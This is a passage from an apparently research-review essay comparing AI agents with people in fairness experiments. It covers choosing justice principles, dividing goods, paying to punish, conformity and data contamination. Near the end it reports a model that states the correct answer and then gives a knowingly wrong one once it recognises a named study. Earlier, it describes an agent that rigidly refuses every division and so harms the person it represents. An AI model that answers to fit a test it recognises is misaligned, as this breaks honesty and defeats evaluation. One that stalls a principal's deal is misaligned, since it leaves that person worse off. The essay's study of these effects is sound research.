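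The rarer choices don't fit this pattern. Groups that chose a range constraint had preferred the floor constraint beforehand, by 20.19 points to 13.33. The five students in the only group that chose the maximum floor had given that principle 10 points, the lowest score of the four, and the floor constraint 26. The discussion overturned their order of preference, but the average scores don't show whether one member argued very well or several gave way.

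Members also often compromised. In 56 of the 76 unanimous groups, at least one member preferred a different principle from the one the group chose. After the group phase, 30 percent of students still ranked something other than the floor constraint first, although some of them belonged to groups that had chosen another principle or failed to agree. People therefore agreed on the floor constraint partly because many favored it from the start, partly because others changed their minds, and partly because some accepted a rule that wasn't their first choice.

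### How the agents' rankings changed

Deck and colleagues compared each agent's initial ranking with the one it gave after the group phase. They report that agents' rankings moved much closer to the group's choice than students' rankings did, and suggest this helps explain why more of the agent groups reached agreement.

The human evidence in this comparison is weak. In describing the result, Deck and colleagues give no figures for the students, and the only source they name for individual rankings is Frohlich and Oppenheimer's book. The book's tables on changing rankings pool the different versions of the experiment, so they do not describe the 34 baseline groups. The tables also give only totals for all students, so they cannot show convergence within groups, which would require knowing how far each student moved towards her own group's choice. They can serve only as a loose benchmark,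 with 57 percent of students ranking the floor constraint first at the start of the session and 70 percent after the vote.

We can learn more about the agents by comparing languages, because that comparison doesn't depend on the human data. Agents with English and Mandarin personas started with similar rankings and quickly converged on the group's choice. Agents with Spanish personas started with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety throughout the discussion, and nearly half of their groups failed to agree.

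This suggests that the English-speaking agents agreed so often largely because they started with similar views. If agents simply gave in to one another, the Spanish-speaking ones should have converged too, since they had up to ten rounds to do so. Small differences in starting opinion can have a large effect on a group of five. If each agent independently has a 57 percent chance of favouring the floor constraint, the rate among the students, all five will favour it at the outset in 6 percent of groups. This rises to 59 percent of groups if each agent's chance is 90 percent, and to 77 percent if it is 95 percent. At these higher rates, groups can reach consensus often with very little persuasion or conformity.

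An agent's change of mind also differs from a student's because the discussion doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A psychologist can ask people again a month later to find out whether they were really persuaded, but an agent's new opinion lasts only as long as its memory or instructions contain a record of what happened. When the agent gives its final "private" ranking, it may be reporting a judgment or just staying consistent with a vote it can still read about. Researchers could check this by asking for the ranking twice, once with the result of the vote in the agent's memory and once with only the arguments.

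### Why agents may converge more

Shared weights are the most obvious reason for agents to agree. Agents that run on the same model were trained on the same text and feedback, so an argument that one produces is likely to convince the others. Deck and colleagues do not specify whether each group used a single model or a mixture. Comparing groups that run on one model with groups that run on five models from different developers would show how much shared weights contribute to agreement.

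The agents also all receive the same written transcript, whereas students in a 25-minute conversation miss things, misremember them and dwell on whatever annoyed them. Fixed turns make every agent contribute equally, so none can stay silent and then hold out in the secret ballot, as a student can. But fixed turns also prevent any agent from dominating the discussion, and a dominant speaker can speed up agreement, so equal turns could either help or hinder agreement.

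Training may add a general tendency to agree. Developers tune chat models to help users, and an agent may treat another agent's message much like a user's. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Weng and colleagues in which language models shifted their answers towards those of their peers. The Spanish-speaking groups show that any such tendency has limits.

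### Why five copies are not five people

A unanimous vote by five people is impressive partly because each of them could have objected for reasons of her own. Five copies of a model have fewer independent reasons to object. The design effect, which earlier adjusted for groups that share a model, works for the members of a single group too. Dividing the number of agents by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent individuals who would provide as much information:

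*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of individuals, *m* is now the size of each group, and *r* is the correlation between its members. Deck and colleagues' main run had 165 agents in groups of five. If the correlation within a group were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 165 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 55. It would be 165 with no correlation and 33, the number of groups, with a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.5, a group of five counts as about 1.7 independent agents.

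The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, because Deck and colleagues do not report the actual value. The formula also applies to the students' final rankings, since their opinions become correlated once they have talked to each other. But before the discussion the students were close to independent, judging by the five groups out of 76, whereas agents running on the same model share its tendencies from the first ranking.

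Agents in different groups can also share a model. If each of the three Gemini models supplied 55 of the 165 agents, and agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size for conclusions about language models in general would be 165 / (1 + 54 × 0.5), or about six.

### Agreement without arguments

In other experiments, agents came to behave alike without being given a reason to prefer any option. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) usually used populations of 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a larger population.

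With all four models tested, the whole population eventually settled on one letter without a leader or a vote. Populations of up to 200 agents did so too. The agents coordinated because they were rewarded for matching. Persuasion cannot explain the result, since one letter is as good as another.

The choice of letter was not entirely arbitrary, because agents could develop a bias towards one letter as they interacted. When agents on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, could choose only between Q and M, they picked M 50.8 percent of the time on their first turn, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction, they picked it 56.3 percent of the time. The bias came from how they responded to their past interactions. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. Unbiased agents would choose Q just as often after the reverse history, Q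 against M and then M against Q, but these agents chose it only 45 percent of the time. As the interactions continued, this asymmetry pushed populations towards M.

Testing these agents one at a time, before they had any history, would therefore have shown no preference and failed to predict the outcome. The same could happen with principles of justice. Initial private rankings are good evidence of which principles agents favour at first, but a group may move toward one that none of its members favoured when asked alone.

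Ashery and colleagues compared their results with earlier human experiments but did not run new ones. People also form conventions without a leader in games of this kind. The resemblance is weaker when a committed minority tries to overturn an established convention. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, the minority had to make up about 25 percent of the group, while the threshold among agents ranged from 2 to 67 percent depending on the model. In their *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025), they describe these tipping points as matching predictions from human experiments. This is fair if it means only that tipping points exist, but such a wide range doesn't match any particular human figure. They say the bias towards certain letters appears specific to language models, and call for tests with people.

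### Agents that copy what they have seen

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, comes closer to a direct test of conformity. Chen put agents into groups with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them share out points for ten rounds. In some runs, Chen replaced the real rounds with an invented history, then let each agent divide ten points between a member of its own group, a member of the other group and itself. The histories contained only behaviour, not arguments about how to share.

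Agents on all 15 OpenAI models gave 1 to 9 points more to their own group when the history showed each group favouring itself. This favouritism nearly disappeared when the history showed everyone sharing equally. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, agents on every model also gave more to the outsider.

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's recent models, shows that conformity can easily be mistaken for principle. It split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in the real rounds, but after an invented history of groups favouring themselves, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. Every copy of the model had opened every real game with an even split, so it only ever encountered equal sharing. The same could happen in a group discussing fairness. If the first agents to speak all propose an income floor, an agent that copies its peers will sound the same as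 one that supports a floor on principle.

Conformity also varies between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own, with a gap of only 0.8 points. So some models have preferences that an observed norm doesn't easily override. Chen compares the models with published findings in social psychology, not with a matched human group, and the results are mixed. For example, people tend to judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same, but several models were more lenient towards the insider.

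### When copies of one model discuss a moral dilemma

Keshmirian and colleagues gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. An agent either answered alone or discussed the dilemma for six rounds with one or two copies of itself, trying to reach a shared judgment, and then privately rated how acceptable the harmful act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

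Groups of agents were more willing than lone agents to accept direct, personal harm for the greater good. In these dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great after a group discussion. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as pulling a switch. Discussion can therefore move copies of a single model away from their shared starting view. However, agents in groups also wrote much more about each dilemma than lone agents did. Giving a lone agent six rounds to reconsider would show how much of the shift came from the extra writing.

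The human comparison again comes from published studies, in which groups of people also became more accepting of such harm. One of those studies attributed the human shift to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues argue that the models shifted for other, varied reasons, including a greater readiness to break moral rules. Their evidence is hard to interpret. For instance, they report that discussion increased impartial concern for everyone's welfare across the models as a whole, but five of their six estimates for individual models are negative.

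In the fairness experiment, agent groups moved towards the floor constraint after discussion. A general shift towards utilitarianism should have moved them towards the maximum average, so the direction of the shift seems to depend on the question. Discussion may also shift people's views on dividing resources in a particular direction. Keshmirian and colleagues mention an experiment by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda in which people who had talked together divided resources less equally, but in a way that did more for the worst-off. The students' rankings changed somewhat similarly, since the floor constraint gained support while the range constraint, which limits inequality, lost it. But the maximum floor, which does the most for the worst-off, also lost support.

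Chen's method could settle much of this for the fairness experiment. A researcher could write a discussion in which four members favour the maximum average, and show it to an agent that has just ranked the floor constraint first. One version would include the members' reasons and the other only their preferences. If the agent switched to the maximum average just as often without the reasons, it would be conforming. Students could read the same two versions to provide the matched human comparison that all three experiments lack.

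## Other fairness experiments with matched human answers

Deck and colleagues' agents had to pick one of four ready-made principles. Other researchers have given language models and people the same concrete problems, such as whether to accept a share of some treasure, how to divide goods among other people, or whether to pay to punish an unfair split. In several of these tasks, as in the group experiment, the models' answers vary less than people's, but models and people share a favourite answer less often. These experiments test single agents, without discussion or voting, but the tasks are closer to decisions an agent might make on somebody's behalf.

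### Five tests of a fair share

Researchers who study fair division use several tests of whether a share is fair. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla are dividing five items. Ann values the bicycle at $50, the camera at $30, the lamp at $20, and the kettle and the clock at $10 each. The five items together are worth $120 to her, so an equal third is worth $40 to her.

Ann's share is envy-free if she values nobody else's share more than her own. It is proportional if it is worth at least her equal third. Often no division of whole items passes either test. When two sisters inherit a single ring, for instance, the one who goes without it has less than half and envies the other. Researchers therefore also use weaker tests:

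- Envy-free up to one good (EF1): if Ann envies someone, removing one item from that person's share would end the envy.
- Proportional up to one good (PROP1): one more item would bring Ann up to her equal third.
- Maximin share (MMS): Ann gets at least what she could guarantee herself by sorting the items into three piles and taking the worst one. This is the position of the cake cutter to whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared people behind the veil.

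Ann's best piles are the bicycle ($50), the camera ($30), and everything else ($40), so her maximin share is $30.

| Ann's share | The other two shares, at Ann's values | Envy-free | Proportional | MMS | EF1 | PROP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle ($50) | $40 and $30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera, kettle ($40) | Bicycle ($50); lamp, clock ($30) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera ($30) | Bicycle ($50); lamp, kettle, clock ($40) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
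| Kettle, clock ($20) | Bicycle ($50); camera, lamp ($50) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kettle, clock ($20) | Bicycle, camera ($80); lamp ($20) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A division passes a test only if everyone's share passes, and the table covers only Ann's. PROP1 is very weak in this example. Ann would pass it even if she received nothing, because adding the bicycle alone would take her above $40.

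### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada. A team that included some of the same researchers had collected the people's answers in 2024. Participants imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items, such as a diamond and a rum barrel. Each participant learned what every item was worth to them, then judged ten shares.

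The task had five versions, with 30 people in each. Some people saw only their own share and others saw all four. Some also learned how much the other pirates valued their own shares and the participant's. In three versions, participants said whether their share was acceptable. In the other two, they said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair. For every person, each model answered the same ten questions in the same order, with its earlier answers in view.

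The models gave the same answer as their human counterpart 55 to 67 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, and Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, had the highest. The rate for GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, was 61 percent. Models and people agreed most often on very large and very small shares, where people also agreed most with one another.

People often disagreed with each other too, so those percentages are less poor than they sound. If the very large and very small shares are left out, the published acceptance rates imply that two people judging the same kind of share would agree at least 55 percent of the time. A program that accepted every share would have matched between 51 and 59 percent of all the human answers. Agreement with individual answers is therefore a rough measure. The models matched the most common human answer on 60 to 82 percent of questions,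 but that measure is also rough because only about four people answered each question.

The acceptance rates show the difference more clearly. Each of the last three rows uses a relaxed version of a stricter test, and every share in those rows failed the stricter version.

| Test the share passed | People | DeepSeek-70B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 82% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
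| Proportional | 66% | 58% | 64% | 48% | 47% |
| MMS | 46% | 42% | 19% | under 1% | 1% |
| PROP1 | 48% | 42% | 21% | under 1% | 1% |
| EF1 | 39% | 34% | 22% | 5% | 4% |

People and models ranked the tests in much the same order, with envy-freeness first and proportionality second. But people accepted nearly half of the shares that passed only a weaker test, while the two most capable models in the table rejected almost all of them.

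DeepSeek-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, is the exception. Its rates are all within eight points of the human ones, closer than those of either Llama or DeepSeek-R1. Han and colleagues tested a dozen models, so one of them might come close to the human figures by chance. They also found that the smallest models barely distinguished between the tests. A model can therefore look more human by applying its standard less consistently, and some of the human variation may itself be carelessness.

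### How the question changed the answer

The wording of the question strongly affected people's answers. They found 73 percent of shares acceptable when asked directly, but kept only 31 percent when they could swap. Phi-4's rate fell almost as much, from 63 to 26 percent. The rates for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only slightly, from 30 to 26 percent and from 28 to 26 percent, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25 to 46 percent.

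A pirate who cared only about her own treasure would keep a share only when no other was worth more to her. One in five shares in these versions was designed to be envy-free, and some of the proportional shares would have been envy-free too, so such a pirate would keep roughly the 26 percent that the two newer models kept. These models gave nearly the same answers to both questions, which suggests that they treated "is this acceptable?" much like "could you do better?". People treated them as very different questions, which seems reasonable because someone can want a better share without thinking her own unfair.

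Han and colleagues also had another language model classify the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When the question was about swapping and the share was not envy-free, the reasoning mostly concerned the model's own payoff. When the question was about acceptability, the reasoning more often referred to proportionality or envy. A company that deploys such a model may therefore choose a standard of fairness unknowingly by how it phrases the decision.

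Changing the pirates to siblings or competitors usually had little effect on the models' answers, though Phi-4 accepted proportional shares far less often when the story concerned refugees and disaster supplies. A one-sentence persona could have a large effect. With the other shares hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally accepted every share worth at least half the total. When it was told that it was a generous person, it accepted only 37 percent of those shares, presumably because they now seemed too large. The same sentence raised its acceptance of shares that passed only the MMS test from zero to 35 percent. Deck and colleagues' student persona could have had effects of this size.

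### Swaps that help or hurt

One version of the swap question also included how much each of the other pirates valued the two shares that would change hands, which showed whom a swap would help or hurt. When a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, people made it 47.5 percent of the time and every model made it at least 80 percent of the time. When a swap would help the other pirate at the chooser's expense, people made it 17 percent of the time, Gemma 3 made it about 2 percent of the time, and the other six models never made it.

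The models differed more when a swap would benefit only the chooser. People took 72 percent of these swaps. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-4 took 99 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 took 35 percent.

Han and colleagues interpret people's sacrifices as concern for others. That is plausible, but people also rejected half of the swaps that would have left neither side worse off, which generosity doesn't explain. Misreading a long list of numbers could explain both results. This version had only 30 human participants, and the models' choices may reflect better arithmetic as much as less kindness.

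### Training on human answers, and the cost of strictness

Further training on people's answers might help if models are stricter than people. Han and colleagues trained models on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on 310 answers to new scenarios. Before training, Phi-4 mostly answered "no" when asked whether a share was acceptable. Afterward, it always answered "yes". This raised its agreement with people, most of whom had said yes, but the model no longer distinguished fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40 percent. Han and colleagues think the set of human answers was too small to teach the models more than the most common response.

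They also warn that a stricter rule is not necessarily a safer one. Suppose two brothers inherit a house and a car, and both much prefer the house. An agent that represents one of them and insists on an envy-free share will refuse every division that gives him the car, even if he would rather take it than keep arguing. Refusing can help in a real negotiation if a better offer follows. But when no envy-free division exists, holding out cannot produce one, and the delay leaves the brother worse off.

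### Dividing goods among other people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models to divide goods among others, whereas the models in the pirate task judged their own shares. They took ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe and put each one 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked for the fairest division and allowed the models to leave items unassigned.

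In one problem, three people share three items and five units of money. The table shows what each item is worth to each person.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, the values are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 then brings everyone to 45. Fifty-five percent of the human respondents proposed this allocation. It appeared in 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 percent of Gemini's and none from the other two models.

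The equal division leaves some envy, since person 3 would rather have item 1. Giving person 3 the money removes the envy but makes the values unequal, at 45, 40 and 50. Only 13 percent of people proposed that division. When equality and avoiding envy conflicted, people mostly preferred equality.

In another problem, only one division gave everyone exactly the same value. People proposed it more often than any other, in 33 percent of answers. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Models and people sometimes agreed. For example, both left an item out of the division when that avoided envy. But the models' mix of answers differed significantly from the human mix in the problems Hosseini and Khanna compared.

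Exact equality can leave everyone worse off. Hosseini and Khanna give an example in which two people can each have 35 only if one item goes to nobody, while another division gives them 45 and 65. A follower of Rawls's maximin reasoning would choose the second division.

The strong human preference for equality is also surprising because only seven of 81 groups in the group experiments chose the range constraint. The tasks differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that the students were thinking about incomes, and many worried about discouraging work, while nobody has to earn the items in these problems. A model that always favoured equality would match people in these problems but not in the group experiments.

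### Preference or poor arithmetic

A model might fail to propose an equal division because it prefers a different division or because it can't find an equal one. To distinguish these explanations, Hosseini and Khanna turned five problems into multiple-choice questions, with options based mainly on the most popular human answers. GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in every problem, and more than 80 percent of the time in the problem where it had proposed that division once in 100 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose equality more often when given options, while Gemini and Llama almost never chose it in either format.

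This shows that GPT-4o's own proposals poorly predicted what it would endorse. It doesn't show that the model agreed with people, because only a third of them had proposed the equal division in that problem. The model favored equality far less often than people did when it made its own proposals, and far more often in the new format. Agents in the group experiment also choose from a list, in this case of four principles, so those that choose a floor constraint might still divide money quite differently if they had to work out the amounts themselves.

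Poor arithmetic was probably part of the problem. Even with a persona that cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in only about 17 percent of answers, and the other models did worse. All four models date from 2024, and their successors are much better at such calculations, so the one-in-100 figure may be a poor guide to current models.

Hosseini and Khanna also compared two versions of a problem that differed only in whether the person dividing the goods would receive some of them. People's answers did not change significantly, but the models' answers did. In further tests, some models favoured themselves while others made sacrifices. This is an unusual failure of response match, because the models reacted to a change that people largely ignored.

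### Fairness or the largest total

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested three of the same model families on much larger sets of problems. They generated many of the problems at random, typically with five people and 15 items, and took another 4,835 from Spliddit, a website that divides goods for its users. They asked the models to divide the items "fairly" without defining the word.

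On average, the models achieved 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total value but scored only 17 to 36 percent on EF1. At a score of 36 percent, someone values her own share at only 36 percent of another person's, even after the best item is removed from that other share. For comparison, Cookson and colleagues used Spliddit's algorithm, which picks the division that maximizes the product of everyone's values. The algorithm scored 86 percent on total value and 100 percent on EF1.

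The models in Hosseini and Khanna's study found envy-free divisions fairly often, which seems to conflict with Cookson and colleagues' result. The number of items may explain part of the difference. Hosseini and Khanna's problems had three to six items, while Cookson and colleagues used 15 and told the models to answer without any written reasoning. Giving each item to whoever values it most is easy even with 15 items, but checking for envy requires comparing whole shares.

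But difficulty doesn't fully explain the results. Cookson and colleagues rewrote the task as a mathematical puzzle that asked for the EF1 property without mentioning fairness or goods. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then kept their EF1 scores steady as the conflict between EF1 and total value grew, which they had not done when asked to be fair. They could evidently satisfy EF1 more often than their "fair" divisions suggested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to favour total value.

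In the random problems, some people also valued nearly everything more highly than others did, so maximising total value meant giving them most of the items. The models did better on EF1 in the Spliddit cases, where every user has the same 1,000 points to spread across the goods. This is a reason to be cautious about letting a model divide goods by the values people report, since anyone could gain by inflating theirs.

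None of this measures whether the models agree with people about what is fair. The Spliddit records show what users wanted, not which division they thought was fair, and Cookson and colleagues say that people still need to evaluate the models' divisions.

### An early hopeful result

In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed that language models could serve as simulated people in economic experiments. One of his tests reran games by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which a person chooses between two ways of paying herself and somebody else. For example, she might either take 600 and give the other person 400, or take 300 and give the other person 700. Han and colleagues still cite Horton's paper as evidence that models replicate human choices in fairness experiments.

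The latest revision of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) is more cautious about these games. It reports that newer models without a persona made choices "quite different" from people's. Llama 3 70B tended to favour its own payoff, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model tended to favour the largest total. In one game, people were divided almost evenly between 400 each and an unequal option with a larger total, a split that a model with a fixed preference cannot reproduce.

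Horton and colleagues then tried to recreate the mix of human choices. They gave each agent a persona that cared only about equality, only about the total payoff or only about its own payoff. For each model, they calculated the mix of personas that best fitted the human choices in six games. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 53 percent self-interested agents, 37 percent focused on the total and 10 percent focused on equality. For the other three models, it included no agents focused on equality, which is another sign that people's concern for equality depends on the task.

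The researchers tested these mixes on games they hadn't used to choose them, in which two players move in turn. The average squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094, a real improvement. But the square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 31 percentage points, down from 43. If 60 percent of people chose an option, a prediction of 29 percent would be an error of typical size.

### Paying to punish unfairness

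In a third-party punishment game, an observer can give up money to punish someone who treated another person unfairly. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran one with 1,017 people and 4,068 agents. Each person had four counterpart agents, each on a different model, with a persona that gave the person's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires.

In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer had ten points and could pay a stated price, from zero to nine points, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The 60 rounds covered every combination of split and price.

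People punished more when the split was more unequal, and less when punishing cost more. The models mostly behaved as if any inequality deserved punishment. Their punishment rates jumped between a 15–15 split and a 16–14 split, then changed little as the split became more unequal. All four models punished more than people overall, and price generally had less effect on them. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price than the other two, but still less sensitive than people.

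Before each decision, people and agents also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. Liu and colleagues measured how much each rating, the unfairness of the split and the price of punishing contributed to predicting who punished. Among people, price accounted for 31 percent of the total and the pleasantness rating for 21 percent. Among the reasoning models, the pleasantness rating accounted for more than 40 percent. Price accounted for no more than 28 percent in any model. Liu and colleagues conclude that models give emotion more weight than cost.

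The prediction figures only weakly support that conclusion. Agents give their ratings after reading about the split. If a model rates every unequal split as unpleasant and also punishes every unequal split, its ratings will predict punishment very well even if they don't influence it. For GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the best predictor of punishment was the unfairness of the split, not the rating.

In a second, more informative experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the emotion questions from some sessions and found that people and models both punished less without them. The effect was larger for three of the four models than for people. So the ratings, or being asked for them, change decisions. But a question about feelings may also hint that anger is expected, and a model trained to infer what its instructions imply could respond to that hint.

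### Models that rarely punish

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, used almost the same game with 54 people and five models. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 often punished unequal splits, largely regardless of what it cost to punish. Qwen 2.5, a small Alibaba model, rarely punished anyone. DeepSeek and Qwen models also differed from people in opposite directions in the public goods game described earlier.

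Zhou and colleagues found that the GPT models, including GPT-3.5, were closest to people, but Liu and colleagues ranked GPT-3.5 furthest from people among their four models. The results conflict even though the studies used the same game and share two researchers. The researchers used different personas for their agents and compared them with different samples of people, and either difference could explain the conflict. One set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model's attitude to punishment is human-like.

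### What a cost means without money

Liu and colleagues suggest that models may punish so rigidly partly because they have no real stakes. A person who pays nine points to punish leaves with less money, but an agent only outputs its choice, and the nine points have no later effect on it. For agents, the experiment therefore measures whether a number in the instructions changes their answer.

The human stakes were tiny. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost a little over one US cent, and a person who never paid to punish kept 6 yuan over the whole session, less than a dollar. People still punished less as the price rose, perhaps because they cared about the cents or because they treated the points as a score worth protecting. If they treated the points as a score, money matters less to the comparison than it seems, because a model could do the same.

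The pirate task supports this possibility. Its treasure was imaginary, yet GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Phi-4 took nearly every swap that raised their own total, so a symbolic payoff can influence a model strongly. Its influence seems to depend on whether the task presents the payoff as the goal or as something to give up in order to do the right thing. This comparison is loose because those three models did not play the punishment game. DeepSeek-R1, which did both tasks, turned down most of the purely selfish swaps and punished much more than people did. It may give less weight to its own payoff.

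A fairer test would have half of the human participants play for cash and half for points they know are worthless. If the unpaid group punished as freely as the models, the lack of stakes would explain the difference. If it still held back at high prices, the difference would have to come from how the models weigh costs. Researchers could also give an agent's points a use, for example by letting it spend them in later rounds or by paying them to a real person it represents. Deck and colleagues' bank balance raises the same problem.

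### Which kinds of match held

The table compares the tasks that have human answers, with the group experiment for reference.

| Task | Modal match | Distributional match | Response match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a principle (Deck and colleagues' Gemini groups) | Yes | Uncertain, agents probably more uniform | Not tested |
| Judging one's own share (Han and colleagues) | On 60 to 82 percent of questions | Close for DeepSeek-70B, poor for the most capable models | Close for Phi-4, weak or reversed for the most capable models |
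| Dividing goods (Hosseini and Khanna) | Not where people favoured equality | No | No, the models reacted to having a stake and people did not |
| Choosing between payments (Horton and colleagues) | Often not | No, though a mix of personas helped | Not tested |
| Paying to punish (Liu and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues) | Varied by model | Mostly not, though the GPT models came close in one study | Usually right for unfairness but too abrupt, and too weak for price |

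These results suggest that the match between the models' and people's most common answers in the group experiment may not generalize. The models gave equality less weight than people did when dividing goods, but more weight when punishing a 16–14 split.

DeepSeek-70B came closest to matching people in all three ways within a single task. When judging its own share, it gave the most common human answer on 82 percent of questions and accepted each kind of share about as often as people did. When it could swap, its acceptance rate fell from 58 to 36 percent, while people's fell from 73 to 31 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer and more capable model, was further from people on all of these measures.

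## Whether agents judge or recall the published result

The full text of *Choosing Justice* is free online, and its main finding is that groups of students who don't know their future incomes usually choose a floor constraint. A language model trained on this finding might favour the floor constraint because it is the known answer. If so, the choices of the 29 Gemini groups that favoured it would show that the models had learned the published result, but not how they weigh a guaranteed minimum against a higher average.

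Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that data leakage could explain the results of the letter-matching experiment by Ashery and colleagues. Data leakage, also called contamination, means testing a model on material from its training data. An agent that reproduces a published answer can cast the same vote as one that works it out.

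### What the objection assumes

Applied to the fairness experiment, the objection needs three premises:

- The models' training data contained the study or a summary of it.
- The models recognise the rebuilt task.
- Recognising it changes which principle they choose.

Gemini's training data very probably contained the study, but outsiders cannot check because Google does not publish the data. Filtering out the book would still leave summaries of it in other words. *soft contamination* reports a search of the training text of the model Olmo 3 for reworded copies of test questions. The search found copies for 76 percent of one set of programming problems and for every problem in another. The usual filters miss such copies because they look for matching strings of words, and training on the copies raised test scores by up to 22 percentage points.

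There is less evidence that models recognise the task. Barrie and Törnberg showed each of 14 models the rules of the letter-matching game ten times and asked whether the set-up reminded them of any social science theory. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. But the question was leading, and naming a type of game is easier than naming a study.

In a harder test, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *CogGym*) gave models without internet access the anonymised materials of 175 published experiments and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. These figures probably understate recognition, since a model may have learned a finding without being able to give the paper's title. The fairness experiment should be easier to recognise than most, because few other studies combine four principles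 of justice, five income classes and a unanimous vote. Deck and colleagues do not report asking their agents about it. They treat what a model learned in training as background knowledge, comparable to a person's life experience. That is reasonable for general knowledge about poverty or taxes, but a model may also have learned the experiment's results, which no student knew before taking part.

The evidence that recognising a study changes a model's answers is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that models matched people only slightly better on studies whose titles they recalled more accurately. The correlations for the three models they report were 0.10 to 0.12, small enough to be due to chance. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small open-weight models on five classic games and found that recognising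 a game did not predict how a model played it. Still, a weak average relationship could hide a strong effect in a few famous studies. A model may also use a result without being able to identify its source. A more direct test is to tell the model which study it is in.

### Agents that know what the experiment is for

People in experiments also try to guess what the researcher expects and may act to suit it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested for this by removing all mention of justice for six groups, and four still chose a floor constraint. Six groups are too few to show whether the wording mattered. The chance of exactly four choosing a floor would be about 26 percent if the true rate were 79 percent, as among North American groups overall, and about 31 percent if the new wording had lowered it to 60 percent.

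In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) did the opposite, giving models classic psychology experiments either as routine tasks or with a prompt that named the experiment. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people working for the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. The OpenAI model gpt-oss-120B never went along when the task looked routine, but did so in 83 percent of trials when the prompt named the study. In these replies it stated the correct answer, then gave the group's wrong answer instead. Deck and colleagues used the same model in their second American set, so at least one model in the fairness experiment can knowingly answer as a participant is expected to.

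Bose also replaced the textbook material with invented content, to see whether the model was repeating a published result. Conformity in the named version fell to 39 percent. In a second experiment, on framing, the effect was larger with invented content. People tend to prefer a sure outcome to a gamble when the options describe gains, and the gamble when the same options describe losses. With gpt-oss-120B, the difference between the two framings was about 2 percentage points without the study's name, 62 with it, and 79 with both the name and an invented scenario. No published figure exists for the invented scenario, so the model cannot have copied one. It may have learned what pattern a framing experiment is supposed to produce. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the increase from 62 to 79 is tentative.

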